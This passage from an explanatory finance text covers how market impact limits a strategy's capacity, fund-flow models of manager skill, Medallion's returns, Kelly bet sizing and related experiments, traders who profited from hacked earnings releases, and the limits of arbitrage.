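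### The most profitable order

The square-root law makes it possible to calculate how large an order should be. Let α be the trader's edge as a fraction of the order, and write the impact as c√Q, where c = Yσ/√V. If the trader pays the full impact on the whole order, the expected profit is

$$\text{profit} = Q\alpha - cQ^{1.5}$$

Profit stops growing when one more dollar of buying adds as much cost as edge, which happens when α = 1.5c√Q. The impact c√Q is then two thirds of α, so at the best size the trader loses two thirds of the edge to impact and keeps one third. Solving for the order and the profit gives

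$$Q^* = \frac{4\alpha^2}{9c^2} \qquad\qquad \text{profit}^* = \frac{4\alpha^3}{27c^2}$$

For the share above, which trades $1 billion a day, the results with Y at 1 are:

| Edge | Best order | Share of daily volume | Impact | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | $6.9 million | 0.7% | 0.17% | $5,800 |
| 0.5% | $27.8 million | 2.8% | 0.33% | $46,000 |
| 1% | $111 million | 11.1% | 0.67% | $370,000 |

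Each time the edge doubles, the trader can invest four times as much before price impact makes a larger order less profitable. The trader also keeps twice as much on each dollar, so the maximum profit is eight times as large. Better analysis therefore raises profit more than proportionally, but only a trader with enough money to place the full order can earn the maximum.

| Money available | Profit with a 0.5% edge | Profit with a 1% edge | Increase |
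|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $4,400 | $9,400 | 2.1 times |
| $27.8 million | $46,000 | $185,000 | 4 times |
| $111 million or more | $46,000 | $370,000 | 8 times |

A trader with an edge of 0.5% makes the most from this trade, $46,000, by investing $27.8 million. Capital beyond that adds no profit unless the edge is also larger, so a trader with $10 billion can do no better. An order of $62.5 million earns nothing because its price impact equals the whole edge, and any larger order loses money. Large funds therefore need many different trades, or shares that trade in very large amounts.

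How much money a strategy can absorb also depends on how long its trades last. Suppose one trader makes 0.5% on trades that last one day, and another makes 1% on trades that last eight days. The slower trader makes twice as much per dollar on each trade but trades an eighth as often, so he earns a quarter of the percentage return and needs four times the capital to make the same number of dollars a year. Fast strategies tend to earn very high percentage returns on limited sums, while slow ones can absorb more money at lower returns.

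### How far to trust the calculation

The factor of eight depends on the exponent. Doubling the edge would multiply the profit by about six with an exponent of 0.6, and by about eleven with 0.4. Capacity also depends on the square of Y, so Vasaikar's two estimates for Apple imply a best order two to nine times as large as the one above. In the table, the best order for an edge of 1% is already slightly above the range in which researchers have tested the law.

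Treating the full impact as the cost is also a simplification. Bouchaud and his co-authors note that the price rises along a square-root curve while the order is in progress, so the buyer pays on average only about two thirds of the final increase. That alone would raise the best order from 2.8% of daily volume to 6.3%. But the trader must also sell the shares later, and if selling costs as much as buying, the best order falls to about 1.6%.

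Actual costs may be much lower for a careful trader. Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz (2018), in *Trading Costs*, analyzed $1.7 trillion of trades by a large money manager in 21 countries and found costs about a tenth of earlier estimates. Their 2012 draft, *Trading Costs of Asset Pricing Anomalies*, concluded that some well-known strategies could absorb more than ten times as much money as previous studies suggested. All three were affiliated with AQR, Pedersen's firm, so they had a reason to want capacity to be large. But they used the manager's actual trades, while most of the estimates they criticize came from public data on other people's trading.

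The calculation also assumes that traders know their edge. Someone who thinks it is 0.5% will buy $27.8 million of shares, because that size looks most profitable. If the edge is really 0.33%, the price impact cancels it and the average profit is zero.

Rivals with the same idea also reduce a strategy's capacity. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (Maitrier and Bouchaud, 2025) discusses evidence that the combined net buying of all traders moves prices roughly in proportion to its size, whereas the impact of a single large order seems to grow less than proportionally. If ten funds buy the same underpriced share, each pays a higher price because the other nine are buying too.

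### Why investors in a skilled fund may earn nothing extra

A trader who invests only their own money can stop adding to a strategy once it reaches its most profitable size. A mutual fund manager invests other people's money, and investors send more after a good year. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) uses this to explain how fund managers can be skilled even though their investors earn no more than they would in an index fund.

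Berk and Green assume that some managers are better than others, but nobody, including the manager, knows exactly how good a manager is, and everyone learns about it from the fund's results. The cost per dollar of active management rises with the amount managed, because larger trades move prices more and the manager runs out of good ideas. Investors add money to any fund they expect to beat an index fund of the same risk after costs and fees, and withdraw it from any fund they expect to do worse. They stop only when they expect the fund to match the index fund.

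Suppose investors expect a new manager to beat the index by 6.5% before costs. In this example, the costs of active management are invented: 1% of the money actively managed at $100 million, 2% at $200 million, and so on. The manager adds the most value by actively managing $325 million, where costs take half of the 6.5% and leave $10.6 million a year. The fund charges a fee of 1.5%, and investors keep adding money until the fund reaches $704 million. The manager actively invests $325 million and holds the index with the rest. The fee on $704 million is $10.6 million, so the manager collects all the value the skill adds and investors can expect only the index return.

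Now suppose the fund beats the index by 5.5 percentage points after costs in its first year. Given the amount of luck Berk and Green assume, investors should raise their estimate of the manager's ability from 6.5% to 7.5%. New money arrives until the fund reaches about $940 million, and the manager's income rises by a third to $14.1 million. Investors' expected advantage in the second year is again zero. A persistence test would find no persistence, even though the manager is skilled and now earns more because of that skill.

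Berk and Green set their model's parameters to roughly match how many real funds survive and how much money investors add after good results. The model then implies that the average manager could beat the index by 6.5% a year on the first dollar invested, and that about 80% of managers could beat it by more than a 1.5% fee on that dollar. These figures describe a fund so small that it has no impact costs, which is why they seem high next to the studies of fund performance.

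Berk and Green infer skill from how investors move their money, and this inference is vulnerable because it assumes that investors are rational. If people put money into last year's winners only because they did well, the same flows could occur with much less skill. The model also fits the worst funds badly. It predicts that investors will leave a bad fund until its results recover or it closes, but Carhart found that the worst funds kept losing to the market. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that Berk and Green also account incorrectly for how a fund's own gains and losses move it away from its best size. Farnsworth offers a different model in which investors still learn about managers from their results.

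Skilled managers attract more money, which makes it hard to test directly whether growth hurts a fund. If large funds do as well as small ones, size may be harmless, or better managers may be making up for the harm. *Scale and Skill in Active Management*, by Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2015), tries to separate these explanations by comparing each fund with itself at different sizes. But a lucky year makes a fund grow, and ordinary years usually follow, so growth appears to cause the decline. After correcting for this bias, they still estimated a negative effect of growth, but it was too small to distinguish from chance.

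The evidence that size hurts returns was much stronger for the industry as a whole than for individual funds. When active funds owned more of the stock market, each fund did worse against its benchmark. This would explain why a typical fund's results get worse as it ages. But the industry's size changed slowly over several decades, so other changes during that time, such as faster computers or more trading by hedge funds, could explain part of the pattern.

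Some evidence links new money to falling alpha in individual funds. Hedge Fund Alpha's *When Fund Flows Take The Fun (Alpha) Away* describes a study in which the effect was strongest in smaller, more active funds with higher fees. Such funds are more likely to own shares that are hard to trade, which is consistent with market impact causing the decline.

### Measuring skill in dollars

If Berk and Green are right about how investors move their money, alpha is a poor measure of skill. A brilliant manager with $10 billion and a mediocre one with $100 million could both have an alpha of zero after fees. In *Measuring skill in the mutual fund industry*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2015) therefore multiply a fund's alpha before fees by the money it manages and call the result *value added*. A $10 billion fund that beats its benchmark by 0.5% a year before fees adds $50 million a year.

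The average fund added about $3.2 million a year by this measure. The sample covered more than 6,000 funds over more than 30 years, according to the Investment Adviser Association's *Measuring Active Managers' Value Added* (2019). Differences between funds lasted up to ten years, far longer than studies of percentage returns usually find. Investors also seemed able to recognize skill, since better funds attracted more money and collected more in fees, and funds that collected more went on to add more value.

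The results were very unequal. According to CXO Advisory, the average fund added $270,000 a month, but the median fund lost $20,000. More than half of the funds therefore destroyed value even before fees, and a minority of very successful ones made the average positive. Skill is rarer than one might infer from the $3.2 million figure, but it can be worth a great deal of money to someone who also has a large fund.

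Measuring value added in dollars also has drawbacks. A large fund with a little luck can appear to add more value than a small fund with real skill. Value added is also calculated before fees, so most of it may go to the manager rather than to investors. Alpha after fees is still the right measure for someone choosing a fund, but value added is a better guide to how much money analysis can take out of the market.

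### The Medallion fund

The managers in Berk and Green's model accept any money that investors offer. Renaissance Technologies, the firm founded by the mathematician James Simons, instead limited the size of its Medallion fund, and the fund's results suggest what great skill can achieve when the owners control the size. Medallion opened in 1988 with $20 million, and Renaissance later restricted it to the firm's employees. The fund uses mathematical models to make short-term trades in many kinds of assets.

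Renaissance told Congress that its model's individual predictions are profitable only slightly more often than not, according to Blackwell's summary of the testimony, so the model makes a very large number of them. As with the trader who wins 51% of even-money bets, many small edges can add up to a reliable profit. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* reports that Medallion didn't lose money in any year from 1988 to 2018 before fees. The fund also tended to move slightly against the stock market, so a rising market cannot explain its returns.

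Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, list the fund's size and profit for each year, which they took from Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book about Simons. Averages from their figures show how it grew:

| Period | Size at the start of each year | Average yearly return before fees | Average yearly profit before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2001 | $20 million to $3.8 billion | 53% | $0.5 billion |
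| 2002–2009 | about $5.2 billion | 81% | $4.2 billion |
| 2010–2018 | $9.5–10 billion | 72% | $7.1 billion |

Medallion's best year was 2008, during the financial crisis, when it made $7.9 billion on $5.2 billion of capital. Its profits over the 31 years totaled about $104 billion. No published audited accounts confirm these figures, but Simons's fortune, which Forbes estimated at $23.5 billion in 2020, makes profits on this scale believable.

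According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Greatest Fund Ever?* (2026), Medallion came to charge 5% of assets and 44% of profits, so a 70% return before fees left investors with about 35%. The investors were mostly the people who ran the fund, so they paid much of the fees to themselves. Returns averaged 66% a year before fees and 39% after for 1988–2018. The most recent long-run figures, from Of Dollars And Data, are 62% before fees and 37% after for 1988–2021.

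Renaissance kept Medallion small by paying out its profits. The fund began every year from 2004 to 2009 with $5.2 billion, although it earned between $2.6 billion and $7.9 billion a year. In the 2010s it stayed at about $10 billion. Withdrawing money from a fund that earns 70% a year would be strange unless the extra money would earn much less than that. The average return can be high even when extra money earns little because, as the calculation of the best order shows, the last dollar adds no profit at the most profitable size.

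However, the table does not show returns falling steadily as the fund grew. From the middle period to the last one, the fund's average size rose by $4.6 billion and its average profit by $2.9 billion, so the additional money seems to have earned about 62%. Presumably the firm raised the limit because its models had improved or it had found more to trade. The $10 billion limit was therefore the firm's estimate of how much Medallion's strategies could absorb at the time, and it had a strong incentive to estimate this accurately. Better strategies might have raised the limit again.

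Medallion's positions were also much larger than its own capital, because it borrowed heavily. Options it bought from banks, which a Senate subcommittee investigated in 2014, allowed leverage of up to about 20x, compared with 2x in an ordinary American brokerage account. If leverage averaged 10x, a 72% return on capital would be only about 7% a year on positions. If the fund also replaced those positions every two days, it would have kept less than 0.06% on each trade after costs. An edge that small is worth little to someone who cannot borrow cheaply, trade at very low cost and repeat the bet thousands of times.

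The payouts also make Medallion's returns easy to misread. The finance professor Bradford Cornell calculated that $100 fully reinvested at the reported returns would have grown to $398.7 million by the end of 2018, according to a summary by CXO Advisory. Guo and Liu point out that the fund's original $20 million would have become $78 trillion at that rate, more than the value of the American stock market. Nobody could have earned that much, because the fund could not absorb the money.

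Guo and Liu instead add up the profits the fund made and get a growth rate of 31.8% a year before fees. This is probably too low, because they assume that profits earned nothing after the fund paid them out. That assumption also makes their growth rate fall over time, from 51.8% a year before 2002 to 19.1% afterwards, even though the fund's yearly returns rose. They estimate that Simons's own wealth grew by 25.6% a year from 1988 to 2020, based on a guess that he started with $14 million. The fund thus had an average return of 66% and made profits of about $104 billion, but the growth rate for its owners was closer to 30%.

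### What Renaissance earned for outsiders

Medallion was closed to outside investors, but from 2005 they could buy the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund (RIEF). RIEF mostly buys shares and aims to beat the S&P 500. Renaissance later added a futures fund and a more diversified fund (RIDA). These funds had access to the firm's research, and RIEF alone grew to nearly $36 billion by the start of 2020, more than three times the size of Medallion.

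Their results have been far more ordinary. Renaissance closed the futures fund in 2015 after it had returned 2.86% a year since 2007, according to a report quoted in Alpha Architect's *Don't believe in financial market unicorns* (2015). The other two have had some good years. RIEF made 21.5% and RIDA 10.7% in 2016, according to Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020). In 2024 they made 22.7% and 15.6%, respectively. But Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It* reports that Cornell called Medallion's record "extraordinary" and found the outside funds' returns "relatively mundane".

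YCharts lists yearly returns for a fund that is almost certainly RIEF, judging by its August 2005 opening and 22.3% return in 2024. The fund lost 20% in 2020, gained 20% in 2021 and made 3.3% in 2025. From 2019 to 2025 it returned about 6.4% a year, while the S&P 500 more than doubled. It lost 5.1% in the first five months of 2026. Returns can also swing sharply within a year. RIEF rose 12.65% in November 2025 after a bad October, which left it up only 2.34% for the year to date (Taub, 2025, *Renaissance's Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November*).

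Investors responded much as Berk and Green would expect. Institutional Investor's *Renaissance Suffers Huge Losses* reports that RIEF's assets fell from nearly $36 billion in early 2020 to just under $20 billion in 2025. Renaissance also warns about market impact, saying that the outside funds can hold large positions that are "difficult to exit quickly without affecting their prices".

The gap between Medallion and RIEF does not isolate the effect of capacity, because the two funds do different things. Medallion makes short-term trades in many markets, while RIEF holds shares for longer and depends more on the stock market. Renaissance's employees also had good reason to keep the best ideas for the fund they owned. But if Medallion's methods had worked on another $36 billion, the firm could have used them in RIEF and charged outsiders a high fee for the results. Instead, it offered them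 a slower and much less profitable strategy, which suggests that its best methods could not absorb their money.

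## How much is foresight worth without sound bet sizes?

Market impact limits how much a large fund can bet. A small trader can ignore it but can still go broke by staking too much on each trade, even when most of the trades are good. How fast a trader's money grows therefore depends on bet size as well as edge.

### The Kelly criterion

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a gambler can bet on it repeatedly at even money. Staking everything on every flip gives the highest average winnings, but the first tails leaves the gambler with nothing. Staking a dollar at a time is safe but slow. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out the stake that makes money grow fastest over a long series of bets.

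A gambler who stakes a fraction *f* of current wealth multiplies that wealth by 1 + *f* after a win and by 1 − *f* after a loss. If *p* is the chance of winning, the long-run growth rate per bet is

$$g(f) = p\ln(1+f) + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

The logarithms turn repeated multiplication into a sum, and a *g* of 0.02 means growth of about 2% per bet. At the best stake, betting slightly more neither raises nor lowers growth, so the slope of *g* is zero:

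$$\frac{p}{1+f} = \frac{1-p}{1-f} \quad\Rightarrow\quad f^* = 2p - 1$$

This is the *Kelly criterion* for even-money bets. With a 60% coin the best stake is 20% of current wealth. The average gain is then 4% per bet, but wealth grows by only about 2%, because a win followed by a loss leaves the gambler with 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of the original money. Here is what happens to $25 over 300 flips at different stakes:

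| Stake | Average gain per bet | Growth per bet | Median result | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | $2,300 | $9,500 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | $10,500 | $3.2 million |
| 30% | 6% | 1.5% | $2,100 | $977 million |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | $12 | $266 billion |

The average result keeps rising with the stake because a few very lucky gamblers win almost all the money. The median gambler does best when staking 20% of their money on each bet and loses money at 40%, even though every bet is favorable.

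Real edges are usually much smaller. At *p* = 0.52, the best stake is 4% of capital and growth is 0.08% per bet, which compounds to about 22% over a year of 250 independent bets. Edward Thorp, a mathematician who used the criterion first to beat casinos and then to invest, works through the case of *p* = 0.53 in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (2006). The best stake is then 6%, and doubling the money takes about 385 bets. A gambler who keeps staking more than about 12% will eventually lose nearly everything.

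### The same rule for leverage

A trader in shares or bonds chooses a level of leverage instead of a stake. A position that gains 10% and then loses 10% ends up 1% down, so swings of 10% cost about 0.5% of growth each time. In general the cost is half the variance, and leverage of *L* multiplies the variance by *L*². If the positions earn an average of μ a year above the safe interest rate, with volatility σ, then growth above the safe rate is roughly

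$$\text{growth} \approx L\mu - \frac{L^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

Expected return rises in proportion to leverage, but the drag on growth from volatility rises with the square of leverage. Growth is highest at leverage *L* = μ/σ², where μ is the expected return and σ the volatility without leverage, and it falls to zero at twice that leverage.

Suppose the fund from the discussion of persistence, whose 2% alpha typically varies by 4 points a year, hedges away its other risks. Its growth is highest at leverage of 0.02/0.04², or 12.5x, where it grows by 12.5% a year above the safe rate. At 25x, it grows no faster than the safe rate. The same is true at 12.5x if its true alpha is only 1%. The fund could easily overestimate its alpha by that much, since it needs about 16 years of results to show that its alpha is not luck. At 12.5x, its value would also swing by about 50% in a typical year, and its lenders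 might force it to sell long before it earned the average return.

### Growth depends on the square of the edge

For small edges, the growth rate from *N* independent even-money bets a year at the Kelly stake is about

$$\frac{N(2p-1)^2}{2}$$

The 60% coin has an edge of 20% of the amount staked. That is five times the edge at 52%, and it gives 25 times the growth per bet. Ten bets a year at 60% therefore produce about as much growth as 250 at 52%. Better analysis raises growth more than proportionally, as it does dollar profit.

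Richard Grinold, a researcher in investment management, published a closely related rule in 1989 and called it the fundamental law of active management:

$$\text{information ratio} \approx \text{skill} \times \sqrt{\text{breadth}}$$

Skill is the correlation between a manager's forecasts and what happens, which is 2*p* − 1 for even-money bets. Breadth is the number of independent bets a year. The information ratio is skill times the square root of breadth, so for the trader who wins 52% of 250 bets it is 0.04 × √250, or about 0.63. Half its square is 0.20, the same growth rate as before.

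Independent bets are hard to find. If the trader holds all 250 positions at once and the results of any two have a correlation of just 0.02, the positions are equivalent to about 42 independent bets. Yearly growth then falls from 22% to about 3%. A fund with 250 positions that all depend on the same view of interest rates has a breadth close to one.

Both formulas also assume that the edge stays the same as the bets grow. That is reasonable for someone with $100,000, but market impact makes it false for someone with $10 billion.

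### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued against the Kelly criterion for decades. His main point was that fast long-run growth is only one thing an investor might want. The Kelly stake is best for someone who values every doubling of wealth equally, whether from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $1 million to $2 million. Most people are more cautious than that. Samuelson also stressed that a Kelly bettor is never guaranteed to finish ahead of a different bettor, or even to make a profit, however many bets they make.

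Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, accepts these points and illustrates them. Ziemba is a long-time advocate of the method who reports teaching it to James Simons of Renaissance in 1992. He describes a simulation of 700 bets in a row, each with an edge of 14%, starting from $1,000. The simulation ran 1,000 times at the full Kelly stake and at half of it:

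| | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Worst final wealth | $18 | $145 |
| Share of runs that ended with a profit | 87% | 95% |
| Share that ended above $100,000 | 16.6% | 0.1% |

One unlucky full-Kelly bettor lost 98% of the money on 700 good bets.

The usual reply to Samuelson is to bet a fraction of the Kelly stake, most often half. By the leverage formula, half the stake keeps three quarters of the growth with half the volatility. The chance of ever falling to half the starting money drops from about 50% to about 12.5%. Half stakes also protect a trader who has overestimated the edge. Maclean, Thorp and Ziemba (2024) write in *Long-term capital growth* that the Kelly criterion's main disadvantage is that it can recommend very large bets, so even its supporters treat it more as an upper limit than as a target.

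### A coin with known odds

The coin game tests bet sizing on its own, because the players need no analysis. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2016) gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. Most were students of economics and finance or young professionals at financial firms. The instructions stated in bold that heads would come up 60% of the time. Players could bet any part of their balance on heads or tails and keep what they had at the end, up to a $250 limit they learned of only when they came close to it.

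Someone who staked a constant 10 to 20% on heads would have had a 95% chance of reaching the limit. Only 21% of the players reached it. Another 28% went bust, which Haghani and Dewey defined as finishing with less than $2, and a third of all players lost money. The average payout was $91, compared with just under $240 for a sensible strategy, so the players earned less than a third of the available profit.

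Their stakes averaged 15%, which is about right, but varied wildly. Eighteen players bet everything on a single flip. Some raised their stakes after losses to win the money back, and others bet small fixed amounts throughout. Two thirds bet on tails at least once, and those who did it often were more likely to choose tails after a run of heads. Only five had heard of the Kelly criterion, and of those, one barely doubled the $25 and another only broke even.

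Playing with someone else's $25 probably made people more reckless than they would be with their savings. Still, they wasted most of a large edge, and doubt about the odds is hard to blame for this, since three quarters of those who answered a question about it afterwards said they believed the stated odds.

### Tomorrow's front page

Markets have no stated odds, so a trader has to judge both which way to bet and how much. The writer and former trader Nassim Taleb has suggested that an investor who got the news 24 hours early would go bust in less than a year. Elm Wealth's *When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) describes an experiment inspired by this remark. Haghani, who founded the investment firm Elm, has co-written a book on bet sizing, so he had reason to hope the experiment would show that sizing matters.

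In November 2023, Elm gave $50 each to 118 young adults trained in finance, nearly all of them graduate students at four selective American universities. For each of 15 past trading days from 2008 to 2022, they saw the next day's *Wall Street Journal* front page, with stock and bond prices blacked out. They could bet on or against the S&P 500 and 30-year Treasury bonds, with leverage of up to 50x on each. A third of the days had employment reports, a third had Federal Reserve announcements, and Elm drew the rest at random. All 15 days came from the more volatile half of trading days. Elm capped payouts at $100.

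The players chose the right direction in 51.5% of about 2,000 trades. Their average gain was 3.2%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. About 45% lost money, 16% went bust and 20% reached the $100 limit. Roughly 1,500 people who later played online for fun did worse, with a median loss of about 30%.

The players sized their bets poorly. They were right about bonds 56% of the time and about stocks only 48% of the time, yet they made 40% more trades in stocks and used more leverage on them, averaging 13x compared with 10x on bonds. If a typical daily move is 1.25% for bonds and 1.75% for stocks, as Elm assumes, then 10x on bonds was almost exactly the Kelly stake for someone who is right 56% of the time, while the best stake on stocks was zero. The players also didn't bet more when they were more likely to be right.

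Elm then invited five veterans to play, including the founder of one of the ten largest macro hedge funds and the head of trading at a large American bank. They were right 63% of the time, and all of them made money, finishing with an average of 2.3 times their starting wealth. They skipped about a third of the opportunities and bet heavily on a few.

Elm's figures suggest that accuracy mattered more than sizing, although Elm attributes most of the difference to better sizing. When Elm recalculated the students' results with steady leverage of 6x on stocks and 8x on bonds, nobody went bust, and the share who lost more than half their money fell from 28% to 4%. But the average gain rose only from 3.2% to 10%. Simple rules for reading the news, such as betting against bonds when the economy looked strong, were right about 60% of the time and produced a gain of 140%. Elm tried the rules on the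 same 15 days, so hindsight may have helped, but the gap is very large.

The Kelly formula supports the same conclusion. If each trade is an even-money bet, a player who is right 51.5% of the time can expect typical growth of less than 1% over 18 trades, even with perfect stakes. A player who is right 63% of the time can roughly double their money in 20 trades. But the more accurate player would typically make nothing by staking half their wealth each time, which would require leverage of about 29x on stocks. Most of the gain in this game therefore came from good analysis, though players needed good sizing to avoid ruin.

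Five people are too few to support much more than that. Elm chose them because they were successful, and they played without supervision. They had also probably traded through many of the days used in the game, so some may have remembered what markets did. All five bet on the same 30 price movements, so their 63% is much less certain than it would be if it came from about 100 separate trades.

The average of 2.3 also depends heavily on one veteran, who made 5.6 times the starting money. The other four averaged about 1.5. The students' payouts were capped at double their stake, and with the same cap the veterans' average gain would have been about 60% instead of 130%. That is still far better than the students' 3.2%, but it is weak evidence that experience can be taught.

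Six online players gained perfect foresight by replaying the game until they knew how prices had moved on every day. They bet the maximum each time and multiplied their money 70,575-fold. The front page alone is worth far less, because a trader still has to work out how prices will react. Elm estimates that an ordinary cautious investor who could interpret the front pages correctly 60% of the time should pay at most 21% of their wealth for all 15.

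### Traders who bought stolen news

Between 2010 and 2015, hackers broke into the computers of newswire companies, which distribute announcements for other businesses, and sold traders corporate earnings reports hours before publication. The SEC (2016), the American markets regulator, alleged in a court complaint that the hackers stole more than 100,000 press releases and that the traders made over $100 million. One group of traders made more than $31 million from about 1,400 positions, an average of about $22,000 each.

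Levine (2019), in *Knowing the Future Isn’t That Helpful*, reports that the SEC put the success rate of some of the traders at 77%. That is much better than either group in Elm's experiment, which makes sense because a company's earnings should be a better guide to its own share price than a front page is to the whole market. But traders who had already read the news were still wrong almost a quarter of the time.

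They weren't especially good at finding the most profitable news either. Xie (2020), in *The signal quality of earnings announcements*, compared over 1,000 announcements that they traded with those they could have traded but did not. Only 31% of their trades were in the tenth of shares that rose most or the tenth that fell most, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. According to the draft that Levine quotes, the shares they traded moved by an average of 5.15%, while the shares in those two groups moved by an average of 11.3%.

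Earnings reports are hard to interpret because they can contain conflicting signals about the share price. In April 2013, Edwards Lifesciences, which makes heart valves, reported that its earnings per share had risen by 125%, but it also lowered its forecast for the next quarter. The traders bet against the shares, which fell by 22%, and the accounts listed in the SEC's complaint together made about $4.1 million. Someone who read only the earnings figure would have bought the shares. The traders seem to have understood this danger, since they were 40% more likely to trade when earnings and revenue surprised in the same direction, and they avoided companies on which analysts disagreed.

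The profits look small next to what the Kelly formula would allow. A gambler who wins 77% of even-money bets should stake 54% of their wealth on each, and 100 such bets would turn $10,000 into about $48 billion. Several things kept the traders far below that. Staking 54% of their wealth on a share that moves by 5% takes leverage of more than 10x. *Price Revelation from Insider Trading* (Akey, Grégoire and Martineau, 2019) reports that most of the traders were private individuals using personal brokerage accounts. They had at most a few hours to trade, had to pay the hackers a fee or a share of the profits, and spread their trades over many accounts to avoid attention.

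Their own trading cost them money as well. Akey and his co-authors found that when the hackers had access to an earnings announcement, about 15% of the surprise was already in the price before publication. Professional traders apparently noticed the unusual trading and traded in the same direction. *Price Revelation from Insider Trades* (2026), an update by the same three economists, puts the figure as high as 50% for the announcements in the SEC's cases. It also finds that market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, charged more for trading when the hackers had access. The traders using the hacked announcements preferred large companies whose shares are easy to trade, which limited these costs but probably also made them miss some of the biggest price movements.

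A later group made more per announcement. The SEC alleged that between 2018 and 2020 traders with stolen earnings news made at least $82 million from over 500 announcements, or about $160,000 per announcement. Medallion made more in an average week of the 2010s than the first group is known to have made in five years. Prosecutors probably didn't find all of the stolen-news profits, and the traders had to avoid detection. But Medallion earned far more from much less accurate predictions because it had billions of dollars, cheap leverage and an enormous number of bets.

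### Is sizing a form of analysis?

A trader needs to know *p* to calculate the Kelly stake, so sizing depends on an estimate of one's own accuracy. That estimate comes from analysis and can be worth as much as the forecasts themselves. Suppose a trader makes 100 bets a year and wins 55% of them, but half the bets are coin flips and the other half have a 60% chance of winning. If the trader can't tell them apart, the best stake is 10% on each, and wealth grows by about 65% a year. If the trader can, skipping the coin flips and staking 20% on the rest raises growth to about 174% with the same forecasts.

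The veterans who sat out a third of Elm's opportunities may have had this kind of knowledge, but the students seem to have lacked it. About two thirds of the students' bets were right on eight of the 30 opportunities, yet their bets on those eight were no larger than on the others.

However, someone can be good at predicting prices and bad at judging how good the predictions are. A trader who is right 55% of the time but believes it is 60% will stake 20% of their capital, which reduces their growth rate to about zero. An underconfident trader with the same success rate who stakes only 5% still gets three quarters of the possible growth. It takes about 400 bets to distinguish a 55% success rate from a 60% one with reasonable confidence, so frequent traders can learn how much to bet much sooner than people who hold shares for years.

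The coin players failed at a simpler task, since they knew the odds and needed only to keep betting a reasonable fraction of their money. That takes discipline more than insight, and a trading firm can get most of that discipline from a written rule or a few lines of software. So better analysts should usually size bets better too, if their analysis includes an honest estimate of its error. But both Kelly formulas assume that the trader decides when to close a position, and a trader who borrows shares that decision with a lender.

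## Why can a trader who is right still be forced out?

A large enough margin call can bankrupt a trader whose view of the price is correct. Suppose a fund has $100 of capital and borrows $300 to hold $400 of shares, so its leverage is 4x, the most its lender allows. The fund has good reason to think the shares are worth more than their price, but they fall by 20%. The fund now has $320 of shares and $20 of capital, and its leverage is 16x. To get back to 4x it can keep only $80 of shares, so it has to sell the other $240.

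| | Shares | Debt | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $400 | $300 | $100 |
| After a 20% fall | $320 | $300 | $20 |
| After selling $240 of shares at the market price | $80 | $60 | $20 |
| After selling them at a 10% discount | $80 | $84 | −$4 |

If buyers want a 10% discount to take so many shares at once, the sale costs the fund $24, which is more than its remaining capital, so it is bankrupt. Even if it could sell at the full market price, it would miss most of a recovery. If the shares returned to their original price, the $80 of shares it kept would be worth $100, and the fund would have $40 after repaying the $60 it still owed. With a more patient lender, it would have had its $100 back.

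The example assumes the fall and the discount. Three economic models explain why skilled traders may not prevent such a fall, and why they tend to run out of money to hold their positions when they need it most.

### Wrong prices can get worse

*Arbitrage* means buying an asset while selling a nearly identical one at a higher price. If traders could do this without risk, they would quickly correct any wrong price. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, 1990) explain why traders may hold back even when they know exactly what an asset is worth.

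In the model in "Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets" (De Long et al., 1990), two assets pay the same fixed dividend forever. Anyone can exchange the first for $1 at any time. The second is in fixed supply, so its price depends on what others will pay. Some investors are *noise traders*, whose beliefs about the second asset's future price contain random errors. The rest know that the two assets pay the same. But everyone has to sell after one period, and if the noise traders have become more pessimistic by then, an investor who correctly bought the second asset as underpriced may have to sell it for less than they paid.

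If the noise traders' errors average out to zero, the second asset's average price is

$$1 - \frac{2\gamma\mu^2\sigma^2}{r(1+r)^2}$$

Here μ is the noise traders' share of all investors, σ is the typical size of their error, *r* is the dividend, and γ measures how strongly investors dislike risk. Suppose half of investors are noise traders, their typical error is 10 cents, the dividend is 5 cents and γ is 1. The average price is then about 91 cents, although the asset pays the same dividend as the one worth $1. The discount compensates buyers for risk that comes entirely from changes in other investors' opinions.

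Noise traders can earn higher average returns than informed traders if they are moderately too optimistic, because they then hold more of the discounted asset and earn more of the return for bearing its risk. De Long and his co-authors caution that such traders could still be very likely to end up poor, with a small chance of becoming very rich, like the gamblers who stake too much on a favorable coin.

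The result depends on how long the informed traders can wait. If they could hold the asset until opinions recovered, they would buy more of it and its price would move closer to $1. Closed-end funds, which have a fixed number of shares, provide some evidence of this. Their shares often sell for less than the stocks the funds own. A trader can buy the fund and short the stocks, but loses money if the gap has widened by the time they have to sell. De Long and colleagues cite evidence that the gap shrinks when a fund announces that investors will be able to redeem their shares at full value, because the announcement gives traders a date by which the gap should close.

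### Investors leave when the opportunity is best

De Long and his co-authors assume that traders have short horizons. In *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), Shleifer and Vishny derive similarly short horizons from the fact that most professional traders manage other people's money.

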